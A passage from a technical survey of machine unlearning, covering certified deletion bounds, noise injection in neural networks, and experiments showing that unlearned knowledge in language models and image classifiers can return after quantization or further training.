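Because noise also damages the model, Sekhari and colleagues define a limit called the deletion capacity. This is the largest number of examples a developer can remove while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable, whichever examples are removed.

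A rough calculation shows how it depends on $d$. Noise of length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ can raise the loss by about $L\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If the noise has to hide the whole shift, $\sigma$ is proportional to $k/n$, so keeping the loss below a fixed level allows $k$ to be about $n/\sqrt{d}$. After a Newton step, $\sigma$ is proportional to $k^2/n^2$, which allows about $n/d^{1/4}$. Sekhari and colleagues prove guarantees of these two forms. For a million training examples, with all the constants set to 1, they give:

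| Parameters $d$ | $n/\sqrt{d}$ (noise only) | $n/d^{1/4}$ (Newton step, then noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10,000 |

Only the decline in these numbers as $d$ grows is meaningful, because the actual constants depend on the loss and on how strict the certificate is.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, show that the $\sqrt{d}$ is unavoidable for a developer who stores nothing about the training data except the model. If the expected loss may exceed the best achievable by $\alpha$, the largest number of deletions for convex losses is of the order of

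$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon\,\alpha}{\sqrt{d \log(1/\delta)}}.$$

For strongly convex losses, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ replaces $\alpha$. Sekhari and colleagues left open whether a method that stores more information, such as the Hessian, could do better than $n/d^{1/4}$. Their only general upper limit is a constant fraction of $n$ that does not depend on $d$.

That upper limit exists because even perfect unlearning can make a model worse. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of estimating a true average of one half from many random zeros and ones. If every deletion request is for a one, the developer can subtract those numbers exactly, without adding noise, but the new average will be too low. A model retrained without them would have the same error. A drop in performance after unlearning therefore doesn't always mean the edit was too large.

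The Newton guarantee in the table assumes that constants such as $L$ and $\mu$ don't change with $d$, which Pandey and colleagues showed to be false when the number of parameters is comparable to $n$. For that case they prove that one Newton step followed by Gaussian noise still works, provided the number of deletions grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million examples, $n^{1/4}$ is about 32, compared with the 31,600 in the table. (The two results judge accuracy differently, since Pandey and colleagues compare the unlearned model's test loss with the retrained model's.)

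Within that limit, certified unlearning became more accurate as models grew. Pandey and colleagues tested logistic regression with equal numbers of parameters and examples, from 500 to 5,000 of each. After 1, 5 or 10 examples were deleted, the gap in test loss between the unlearned and retrained models shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The amount of data grew along with the model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only the model grows.

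### Adding noise to neural networks

Noise does far more damage in neural networks. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) examined noisy fine-tuning, which certifies unlearning without assuming a convex loss. The method trains the original model further on the retain set, caps the length of each gradient, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight at every step. When they applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, accuracy at sorting photographs into ten classes fell from 88% to below 20%. Another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

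They again attribute this to the length of the noise, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With millions of parameters, the noise overwhelms the capped gradients, so training can't repair the damage as it happens. They derive the minimum noise level needed to certify the result with the existing proof, but note that a better proof or a different algorithm might need less.

Dolgova and Stich's own method divides the weight space into blocks at right angles and works on one block at a time, leaving the others frozen. The noise in each weight has the same standard deviation as before, but with 100 equal blocks the noise vector at any one step is a tenth as long. The certificate adds up the privacy losses from all the blocks. After the last block, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. They report that this largely prevents the collapse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. Every weight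 still receives noise eventually, so the method limits the change at each step but not the total change.

They also change what the noise has to hide. Noisy fine-tuning first shrinks the weights, if necessary, to fit inside a ball of radius $C_0$, then adds enough noise to hide the difference between any two models in that ball. Dolgova and Stich argue that this is too demanding. Suppose the method could turn a trained model into a good unlearned model in far fewer steps than retraining takes. Because the guarantee covers every starting point, the method would also have to produce a similarly good model from random weights in the same number of steps. That would be a faster way to retrain, which contradicts the assumption about how long retraining takes.

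The way out is to use the fact that the original and retrained models are close together. Dolgova and Stich replace the diameter of the ball with a distance $\Delta(\rho)$, defined as the smallest number for which

$$P\big(\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_R \rVert_2 \leq \Delta(\rho)\big) \geq 1 - \rho,$$

where the two training runs share their sources of randomness, such as their random seeds. This distance does the job that $2kL/(\mu n)$ does for convex losses. The difference is that they have to estimate it from experiments, so the certificate is only as good as the estimate.

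### Why deep networks have no single target

The convex bound becomes infinite if the loss is flat in any direction, because it divides by $\mu$, which is then zero. Deep networks have many flat directions, including the rescalings described earlier, and many separate sets of weights that fit the training data equally well. The problem appears even in a model with two weights.

Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. The retained example has the input $(1, 0)$, the forgotten example has the input $(0, 1)$, and both have the answer 1. The original weights $(1, 1)$ fit both examples exactly. Without the forgotten example, any weights $(1, t)$ are equally good. Retraining by gradient descent changes only $\theta_1$ and leaves $\theta_2$ at its random starting value. If one run starts with $\theta_2 = 0.3$ and another with $\theta_2 = -0.2$, they end at distances of 0.7 and 1.2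 from the original weights, and neither distance is more correct. In real networks, as *Unrolling SGD* notes, even two runs with the same starting weights and the same order of data can end at different weights because of tiny differences in rounding.

The example also shows why methods based on the loss can fail to change a model. The original weights make no error on either example, so the gradient of the squared error is zero on both, and neither gradient ascent on the forgotten example nor gradient descent on the retained one changes the weights. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that if a model fits all its training data exactly, updates built from loss gradients, including the Newton step above, don't change it, apart from any noise they add. Their proof covers losses that reach their minimum when the model gives exactly the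 right answer. A language model usually can't reach that point on ordinary text, since most passages could continue in several ways, and gradient ascent does change language models. But a model that has nearly memorized its data can have a milder form of the same problem.

Block and colleagues make the target unique by definition. Among all the weights that fit the retain set, they choose those that minimize some measure of complexity, such as the length of the weight vector. In the example this gives $(1, 0)$, at a distance of 1 from the original. To get there without retraining, they use the gradient of the model's output $f$, which need not be zero when the gradient of the loss is. With squared lengths as the measure of complexity, they look for the change $\Delta\theta$ that solves

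$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \lVert \theta_0 + \Delta\theta \rVert_2^2 + c\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla f(\theta_0, x)^{\top} \Delta\theta = 0 \;\text{ for every } x \text{ in the retain set.}$$

The constraint keeps the answers on the retain set the same for small changes to the weights. It becomes unreliable for larger changes because the gradients of $f$ change as the weights move. The term with $c$ therefore penalizes large changes.

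In the two-weight model, the constraint allows only $\theta_2$ to move, and the solution changes it by $-1/(1+c)$. Without the penalty, the edit reaches $(1, 0)$ exactly. With $c = 1$, it stops halfway, at $(1, 0.5)$, so the model still outputs 0.5 for the forgotten input and half of the forgotten data's effect remains. The size penalty has no benefit here, because the constraint already preserves the retained answer. In a deep network the penalty has a purpose, but it can still leave some of the forgotten data's effect in place. Block and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between these edits and ordinary training on the retain set, so the total change can build up over several rounds.

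They prove that their approach can recover the target exactly for linear models and for networks without nonlinear units. For deep networks, they report better experimental results than existing methods. The target is also a matter of definition. Ordinary retraining would leave $\theta_2$ at its random starting value, so it would reach $(1, 0)$ only if that value were zero. A developer who adopts this definition is aiming for the simplest model that fits the retained data, which may be some distance from any model that retraining would produce.

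Even with an agreed training method, the original model and the forget set may not contain enough information to determine what model retraining without the data would produce. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, suppose the model is the median of its dataset. The datasets $\{0, 5, 6\}$ and $\{4, 5, 10\}$ both have a median of 5, but after the 5 is removed, their medians are 3 and 7. A developer who has kept only the model and the deletion request can't tell whether to move down by 2 or up by 2. In such cases, a rule that sets the size of the edit from the model and the forget set alone can't be right for every dataset.

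Some of the deleted data's influence may also lie outside the weights, in settings such as the strength of a penalty. Developers often choose these settings by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out parts of the data. Retraining without the deleted examples might lead to a different choice, and so to different weights. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the approximate unlearning methods proposed up to 2022 fail when developers chose the model this way.

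### Verification error and limiting change in advance

*Unrolling SGD* recommends measuring unlearning by the verification error, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, because keeping it small also keeps many other weight-based measures small. But calculating it requires the retrained model, and a developer who has that model could use it instead of the unlearned one. The paper therefore develops an estimate that doesn't require retraining.

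The estimate starts from what one example contributed to training. Suppose training used one example per step, a learning rate of $\eta$, and $E$ passes through the data. The example $x^*$ then contributed $E$ gradient steps. If all of them had used the gradient at the initial weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, the developer could undo them by adding them back:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta E\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{init}};\, x^*).$$

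This takes a single gradient calculation, but it is only approximate because the gradients changed during training and each step on $x^*$ also affected later steps on other examples. Both errors tend to grow with the distance the weights travelled during training. The paper's estimate of these errors, called the unlearning error, correlated strongly with the verification error in its experiments.

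This suggests making a model easier to unlearn before anyone asks for a deletion. *Unrolling SGD* adds a penalty to the training loss so that the model converges with weights closer to their random starting values. In tests on two sets of small images and on film reviews, the penalty reduced the verification error of later unlearning with little effect on performance. It doesn't limit how far unlearning itself moves the weights, though, and it can't help with a model already trained without it.

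### A target is different from a cap

The triangle inequality relates the distance to the retrained model to the distance from the original, which is what a change limit caps. If the retrained weights are a distance $r$ from the original, and the unlearned weights $\theta$ must come within $\tau$ of the retrained ones, then

$$r - \tau \;\leq\; \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2 \;\leq\; r + \tau.$$

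The target therefore implies a minimum amount of change as well as a maximum. With $r = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.001$, an acceptable edit has a length between 0.019 and 0.021, so a cap of 0.01 would rule out every acceptable edit. A cap of 0.03 would allow them all, but it would also allow an edit of length 0.02 in the opposite direction, which ends 0.04 from the retrained weights and is worse than no edit. A developer also cannot use $2kL/(\mu n)$ as the required amount of change, because it is only an upper bound on $r$ and the real distance may be much smaller.

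Certificates make the conflict worse. In the example with a million parameters, the noise alone has a length of 212, so any cap close to the true shift of at most 0.02 would rule it out. The certificate is still valid because it compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same kind of noise. A developer who wants both a certificate and a cap on weight distance would have to base the cap on the noise, so for a fixed $\sigma$ the cap would grow with $\sqrt{d}$.

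A cap based on the retrained model would need an estimate of $r$, such as the one Dolgova and Stich use for small image classifiers. When the aim is to remove knowledge, $r$ has no agreed value, and these theorems don't give a minimum or maximum size for the edit.

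## Too small a change: knowledge that returns after rounding or further training

Even where no theorem sets a minimum change, experiments can show that a particular edit was too small. Many unlearned models pass the usual tests of forgetting but recover the knowledge when researchers compress them or train them a little further. Neither is unusual once other people have a model's weights.

### How rounding can undo an edit

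Developers often quantize a finished model, which means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model needs less memory. They do this by rounding each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that this rounding can bring back knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. If a group of weights shares one grid and each weight gets $b$ bits, the step between grid points is

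$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{\,b-1}},$$

and a weight $w$ becomes $\Delta$ times the whole number nearest to $w/\Delta$.

Suppose the largest weight in the group is 0.4. The step is then $0.4/128 = 0.003125$ with 8 bits and $0.4/8 = 0.05$ with 4 bits. Now let unlearning move one of the other weights from 0.110 to 0.111:

- With 8 bits, 0.110 is 35.2 steps from zero and rounds to 35, while 0.111 is 35.52 steps and rounds to 36. The stored value goes from 0.1094 to 0.1125, so the edit survives.
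- With 4 bits, the two values are 2.2 and 2.22 steps from zero. Both round to 2, which is stored as 0.10, and the edit disappears.

If nearly every weight rounds to the same value as it did before unlearning, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original. Rounding leaves most of the original model's knowledge in place, so the rounded unlearned model still has the "forgotten" knowledge.

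Moving a weight by more than a full step $\Delta$ always changes its rounded value. Zhang's team write that a move this large is necessary, but a smaller one can be enough. If a weight goes from 0.1249 to 0.1251, it crosses the midpoint between 0.10 and 0.15, and its 4-bit value jumps by 0.05. If weights are scattered at random relative to the grid, a move of size $\delta$ (smaller than $\Delta$) crosses a midpoint with probability $\delta/\Delta$. In this example, a move of 0.001 has a 32% chance of crossing a midpoint with 8 bits and a 2% chance with 4 bits.

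Each weight that crosses a rounding boundary jumps by a whole step, so the average change after rounding is still $(\delta/\Delta)\cdot\Delta = \delta$. But rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones in more or less random places, and with a coarse grid there may be too few of them to reproduce the edit's effect.

### What came back at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues used the MUSE benchmark, in which a model must forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They unlearned with gradient ascent and with NPO, each alone and with one of two retain losses. The retain loss was either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model on that set. Then they rounded the weights. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage from the novels matches the real text, with 100 for a perfect match.

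| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

On average, models unlearned with a retain loss kept 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These percentages seem to compare each model with the original at the same precision, and the original recites less of the novels at 4 bits. Compared with the full-precision original, the 4-bit models kept about 62%, which is still about three times what they kept before rounding. The 62% averages the scores for reciting passages and answering questions across both datasets.

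The retrained model is the important control. Rounding doesn't make it recite the novels, because it never learned them. The score for gradient ascent alone also stays at zero after rounding, but only because the method wrecked the model, which scored zero on the retain set too. In the other models, rounding undid some of the damage along with the forgetting. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the retain score was 33.7 at full precision and 51.3 at 4 bits, close to the original model's 50.5 at 4 bits. Rounding methods that use sample text to reduce the error gave nearly the same results on the news articles.

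The edits are small because developers combine low learning rates (at most $10^{-5}$ in MUSE) with a retain loss. They have good reason for both precautions. In MUSE's experiments, the model lost about 18% of its performance after gradient ascent with a retain loss and nearly all of it without one.

*QUAIL* measured how far the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model moved when it unlearned the news articles by gradient ascent with retain training. The weights moved by 0.00003 on average and by 0.0165 at most, and 83% of them did not change. Training was partly in bfloat16, so rounding during training may account for many of the unchanged weights. The researchers then rounded the original and unlearned models to 4 bits, using a separate grid for each block of weights, and found that 99.94% of the weights had the same value in both.

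At 8 bits, however, 99.00% of the weights also rounded to the same value, yet the table above shows that the knowledge stayed forgotten. The share of weights that round to the same value is therefore a poor guide to whether the knowledge will return. The difference may come from the remaining weights, which jump to a different rounded value. In a unit with 4,096 inputs, about 41 weights would jump at 8 bits but only two or three at 4 bits. Forty-one jumps could roughly reproduce the combined effect of thousands of tiny changes, but two or three probably could not. Neither team tested this explanation.

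### Making an edit that survives rounding

The obvious remedy is to change the model more, so Zhang's team raised the learning rate to between $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 5 to 20 times MUSE's rate. To limit the damage, they changed only the parts of the network where the forget loss had its largest gradients (the top 10%, 5% or 1%) and froze the rest. This method, which they call SURE, stopped most of the recitation. After rounding to 4 bits, the score on the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and from 66.0 to zero for NPO with retain training.

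SURE also lowered the 4-bit retain scores of the same two models, from 51.3 to 35.5 and from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent and retain training, the score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and the model could no longer answer trivia questions at all. Zhang and colleagues also found SURE very sensitive to its settings. A model that no longer recites a book may still be able to answer questions about it. After NPO with a KL penalty and SURE, the 4-bit model scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, about the same as the original model's 36.8 after rounding.

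*QUAIL* tries to get larger weight changes by asking for larger output changes. Let $z_k$ and $z'_k$ be the scores that the original and unlearned models give to the $k$-th of $K$ possible tokens before these scores become probabilities. On forget-set text, the method adds the loss

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\!\big(0,\; 0.5 - |z'_k - z_k|\big),$$

which is zero once every score has moved by at least 0.5. The argument is that such a large change in the outputs requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding. That doesn't follow, because small changes can add up. If a unit has 4,096 inputs equal to 1, moving each of its weights by 0.00012 changes its output by 0.5, and 4-bit rounding can still erase nearly all of those moves.

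The published results don't show the claimed protection either. Without the extra loss, the recitation score for the news articles rose from zero at full precision to 24.4 at 4 bits. With the extra loss, the 4-bit scores ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, depending on the settings. The original model scored 36.2 after rounding. So *QUAIL*'s weight measurements are good evidence for how the failure happens, but its remedy didn't prevent it.

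Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, use LoRA instead. They freeze the original weights $W_0$ and train two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the new weights are

$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\, BA,$$

where $r$ is the cap on the rank and $a$ a scaling constant. They argue that this concentrates the edit and tolerates learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and above, and that a larger $a$ can amplify it further. They add the product to $W_0$ before rounding, so the edit has to survive the same test as any other.

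LoRA helped most clearly on the novels, when used with gradient ascent and a KL penalty. With LoRA, the model scored zero on questions about the novels both before and after 4-bit rounding. Without LoRA, it scored 34.6 before and 23.6 after. LoRA also gave the rounded model a higher retain score, 50.3 compared with 44.1. The results were less favourable elsewhere. After unlearning with NPO and retain training, the 4-bit model recited more of the news articles with LoRA (37.8) than without it (23.9).

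These experiments don't establish that LoRA fixes the problem Zhang's team found, because that problem hardly appears in them. Without LoRA, gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored zero for reciting the novels at both full precision and 4 bits, whereas Zhang's team saw a rise from 13.0 to 75.6 for the same combination. Several of the other models had not forgotten much even before rounding. Abitante and colleagues also didn't measure how far the weights moved, so the claim that LoRA works by making larger changes is a hypothesis.

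With rounding, size does cause robustness, at least in the sense that too small an edit is lost. If every weight still rounds to the same value, the edit is gone, whatever it achieved at full precision. This depends on how far individual weights move compared with the rounding step, which weight distance doesn't measure. In the earlier example, 7 billion weights move by 0.00001 each, for a distance of 0.84. With a step of 0.05, each weight has only a 0.02% chance of changing its rounded value. If the same distance is concentrated in 250 weights, each moves by 0.053, which is enough to change all their rounded values, though changing so few weights may not remove the knowledge.

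The step depends on the number of bits and the largest weight in the group, not on $N$, so a larger model doesn't automatically need larger changes to each weight for them to survive rounding. It might need them if its largest weights were bigger, or if its developer had to round it more coarsely to fit it into memory.

### Relearning from the retained data alone

Relearning is harder to explain than rounding because no simple threshold determines which edits last. Earlier work on language models found that a little further training could restore unlearned knowledge, even when the new text seemed unrelated to it. But with knowledge, it is hard to tell whether the model is recovering something it still held or inferring it again from other information it retains.

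In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by removing individual training images from image classifiers small enough to retrain. Their main experiments used ResNet-18, a standard network, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. In one version, the forget set was 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. They chose atypical pictures because a network retrained without typical ones still classifies nearly all of them correctly.

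Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes down to around 50%, close to the retrained network's. The researchers then trained the unlearned networks further on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures went back up to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed near 50% after the same further training. The unlearned networks could not have learned the right answers from the retain set, because the retrained network did not, so the information must still have been in their weights.

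The same thing happened with 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes, with another network (ResNet-34), and with a set of images in 100 classes. The effect was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui's team replaced the retain set with pictures that the network had never trained on. Apparently, training again on familiar data helps bring back other data from the same training run. Even a method designed to resist further training, which had worked on language models, gave no protection here.

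### Does distance prevent relearning?

To find out what distinguished the more resistant methods, Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the network's weights from the original. The methods whose networks relearned most easily had barely moved the weights. They included random relabelling, which trains the network on wrong answers for the forget set, and SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original's. Two older methods, which train on the retain set while penalizing large weights, had moved the weights further and resisted relearning better.

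They also looked at the straight path between the two networks. For $t$ between 0 and 1, they calculated the accuracy of a network with weights

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original and $\theta$ the unlearned network. Between the original and the retrained network, accuracy collapses partway along, so a region of bad networks separates them. The two more resistant methods also had such a barrier. SCRUB had none, which suggests that it had made only a slight adjustment to the original solution.

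These are correlations across about a dozen methods, but the team then built methods to move the weights away on purpose:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set. In a network with about 11 million weights, which is the size of ResNet-18, the noise alone has a length of about 66.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set and rewards weight distance from the original.
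- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning trains on the retain set while making the network halfway along the straight path as bad as possible.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest and resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning created the largest barrier but moved the weights a fairly small distance, and it gave less protection. The researchers conclude that distance predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than the barrier does. But the methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest test accuracy.

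Rewarding distance changes it directly, so it gives stronger evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone. But distance may only accompany the real cause. A network that moves a long way while training on the retain set also has to relearn much of what it does, and it may relearn only what the retain set requires. The lower test accuracy is consistent with this explanation, since a network that relearned from the retain set would lose other abilities too.

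Distance from the original weights cannot by itself make unlearning robust. Reordering a network's hidden units, for example, may move its weights far enough to meet a required minimum distance, but the network would relearn exactly as fast as before because each unit would go through the same training in a new position. Ordinary unlearning doesn't reorder units, so distance may still be a useful sign of how much a method has overwritten, but in other experiments, covered in the next section, the placement of an edit predicted robustness better.

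A developer could skip distance and measure the speed of relearning itself. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose adding up the model's error on the forget set throughout relearning:

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \int_0^\infty \big(\Phi_t - \Phi_\infty\big)\, dt,$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the error after relearning for a time $t$, and $\Phi_\infty$ is the error that remains at the end. In practice they add up a limited number of steps. If the gap starts at 1 and halves at every step, the total is 2. If it shrinks by 1% at every step, the total is 100. Two models with the same error straight after unlearning can therefore get very different scores.

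For convex losses and relearning by gradient descent, Tran and Woo prove that

$$\mathrm{RCD} \leq \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\,\big(L_F(\theta) - L_F^*\big).$$

Here $L_F(\theta)$ is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set, $L_F^*$ is the lowest loss that relearning can reach, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget-set loss at the unlearned weights. The formula doesn't include the distance from the original model. In this analysis, relearning can be slow if the model starts with a high loss, or if the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, because gradient descent then moves slowly along the flatter ones.

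Tran and Woo use the bound to design an unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set, trains on the retain set, and mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step. The bound is only an upper limit on how slow relearning can be, so raising it allows slower relearning but doesn't guarantee it.

### Adding noise and training again

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model can behave as if it lacks knowledge that its weights still hold. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on only the English, to show what perfect removal of Korean would look like. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was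 close to zero.

Researchers trained a model that knew Korean to copy an English-only model until their outputs nearly matched. When they then trained both models on Korean, the one that had known it before learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and also learned to copy the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The result was similar in a second experiment, where the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Because the copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, the difference in relearning speed must have come from their starting weights. A developer who measures the size of an edit only by KL divergence would miss this difference.

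Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. The experiment suggests a way to make unlearning last: unlearn first, then distil the result into a new model with random weights. The new model learns what the unlearned one does and doesn't inherit what it merely hides. But this takes a great deal of computation, so Lee's team looked for something in between. Their method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), starts the new model from partly damaged weights:

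$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta\, N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start training and $\beta$ sets its scale. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the coefficient on the retain loss.) With $\alpha = 0$ the weights stay as they are, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the model starts from scratch. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through all the training data once.

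They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 with $\beta = 0.1$. They scored each model's robustness from 0 to 1, where 0 means it relearns as readily as a model after unlearning alone and 1 means it matches a model trained without the unwanted data.

| Noise strength $\alpha$ | Forgetting Korean | Forgetting multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Noticeably slower relearning | Little protection |
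| 0.55 and above | Protection keeps growing | Substantial protection begins |
| Highest settings | Close to a model trained without the data | Close to a model trained without the data |

UNDO needed more computation to provide stronger protection. At its strongest, it matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. Its main advantage over retraining is that people need to label only about 0.01% of the training data, rather than check all of it, because the unlearned model supplies the rest of the guidance.

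Lee's team also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They used $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. Relearning became slower, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off between robustness and retained knowledge. The researchers attributed much of the loss to too little distillation, which used text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

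UNDO changes weights far more than ordinary unlearning does. Multiplying every weight by 0.75 is a relative change of 25% before distillation begins. *QUAIL* found an average change of 0.00003, which is about 0.15% of a weight of 0.02. Any change limit designed for ordinary unlearning would rule out UNDO.

UNDO comes closer to testing whether distance causes robustness than the comparison of image classifiers does, because it varies the size of the change while keeping the same unlearned model as the teacher. More change did bring more robustness. But besides increasing the distance, a larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the network and requires more distillation afterwards. If the noise vector is about as long as the weight vector, raising the noise scale $\beta$ from near zero to 1 makes the initial displacement about 40% longer for the same $\alpha$. Yet Lee and colleagues found that $\beta$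 had little effect for most values of $\alpha$. Robustness therefore seems to depend more on how much of the old network survives than on how far the damage moves the weights.

### Larger edits with less damage

Large edits can be more selective than adding noise. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) introduce REPO and use it to stop language models producing toxic text. Each training example has a prompt with one harmless and one toxic continuation. A small extra network predicts which continuation each token belongs to from the model's internal representation of that token. REPO trains the model to make this prediction impossible, while a KL penalty keeps its outputs on the harmless text close to the original model's.

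Sepahvand's team report that REPO changes the weights more than the comparison methods do, but its effects on the model's internal representations were concentrated in the later layers and on the toxic words. The model also kept its other abilities, with Gemma 2B scoring 42.2% on MMLU after REPO, compared with 41.8% before. So a larger edit doesn't have to make a model less capable, at least when the target is a style of speech and the test is general knowledge.

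The evidence that these larger edits resist relearning is mixed. The team trained each unlearned model a little further on toxic examples, then measured the toxicity of its text on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are for GPT-2 Medium, an older and smaller model, on prompts like the ones used for unlearning. Its toxicity before unlearning was 0.281. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer the harmless continuation to the toxic one.

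| Method | After unlearning | After further training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.169 | 0.053 |
| NPO | 0.143 | 0.202 | 0.059 |
| DPO | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.056 |
| RMU | 0.215 | 0.253 | 0.038 |

REPO's model was the least toxic after further training, mostly because it was the least toxic beforehand. Its toxicity rose about as much as NPO's and DPO's did. On a separate set of prompts it rose less, by 0.088 compared with 0.147 for NPO and 0.133 for DPO. The final toxicity shows how safe the model is after further training, but the increase is a better measure of how much toxicity that training brought back. Judged by the increase, REPO's larger edits didn't consistently make forgetting last longer.

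Where larger changes did seem to help, their size may not be the reason. REPO differs from NPO and DPO in how far it moves the weights, but also in what it trains the model to do and where its effects fall. Sepahvand and colleagues tested one of these differences. When the extra network judged averages over short stretches of text instead of single tokens, the changes to the model's representations spread to harmless words, and the balance between removing toxicity and keeping other abilities got worse.

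## Too large or badly placed a change: damage to the rest of the model

An edit can damage the rest of a model by pushing the weights too far or by changing weights that other abilities also depend on, and gradient ascent tends to do both.

### Why gradient ascent does not stop by itself

Gradient ascent raises the loss $-\log p$, which grows without limit as the probability $p$ of a forget-set token approaches zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that training can raise this loss either by lowering that token's logit (its score before the scores become probabilities) or by raising the logits of other tokens.

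The push gets stronger as the model forgets. If $z$ is the list of logits, $p$ now stands for the whole list of probabilities, and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the forget-set token $y$ and 0 everywhere else, then

$$\nabla_z L = p - e_y .$$

Ordinary training shrinks the gradient by moving $p$ towards $e_y$, while gradient ascent makes it grow by moving $p$ away. With only two tokens to choose from, the gradient's length is 0.014 when the model gives the forget-set token a probability of 0.99, and 1.40 when that probability has fallen to 0.01. In tests of gradient ascent by Zhang and colleagues, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero, and its forgetting score improved briefly before dropping too. They suspect that some divergence is unavoidable because unlearning tries to reverse training, and that this is why NPO only slows the divergence.

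Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, work out what this does to the weights. Let $m$ be the largest amount by which another token's logit exceeds that of the forget-set token, and $C$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

$$m \;\leq\; L \;\leq\; \log(1 + C e^{m}).$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a loss of 100 requires a gap of at least 88 between the largest logit and the target token's logit. If the loss grows without limit, the logits must too. The last layer computes them as $z = W a$, where $a$ is the activation it receives, so $\lVert W \rVert_2 \geq \lVert z \rVert_2 / \lVert a \rVert_2$. If the activations stay bounded, the weights must grow. If the activations grow, so does the gradient for the last layer, because its size is $\lVert p - e_y \rVert_2 \, \lVert a \rVert_2$ and $\lVert p - e_y \rVert_2$ doesn't shrink.

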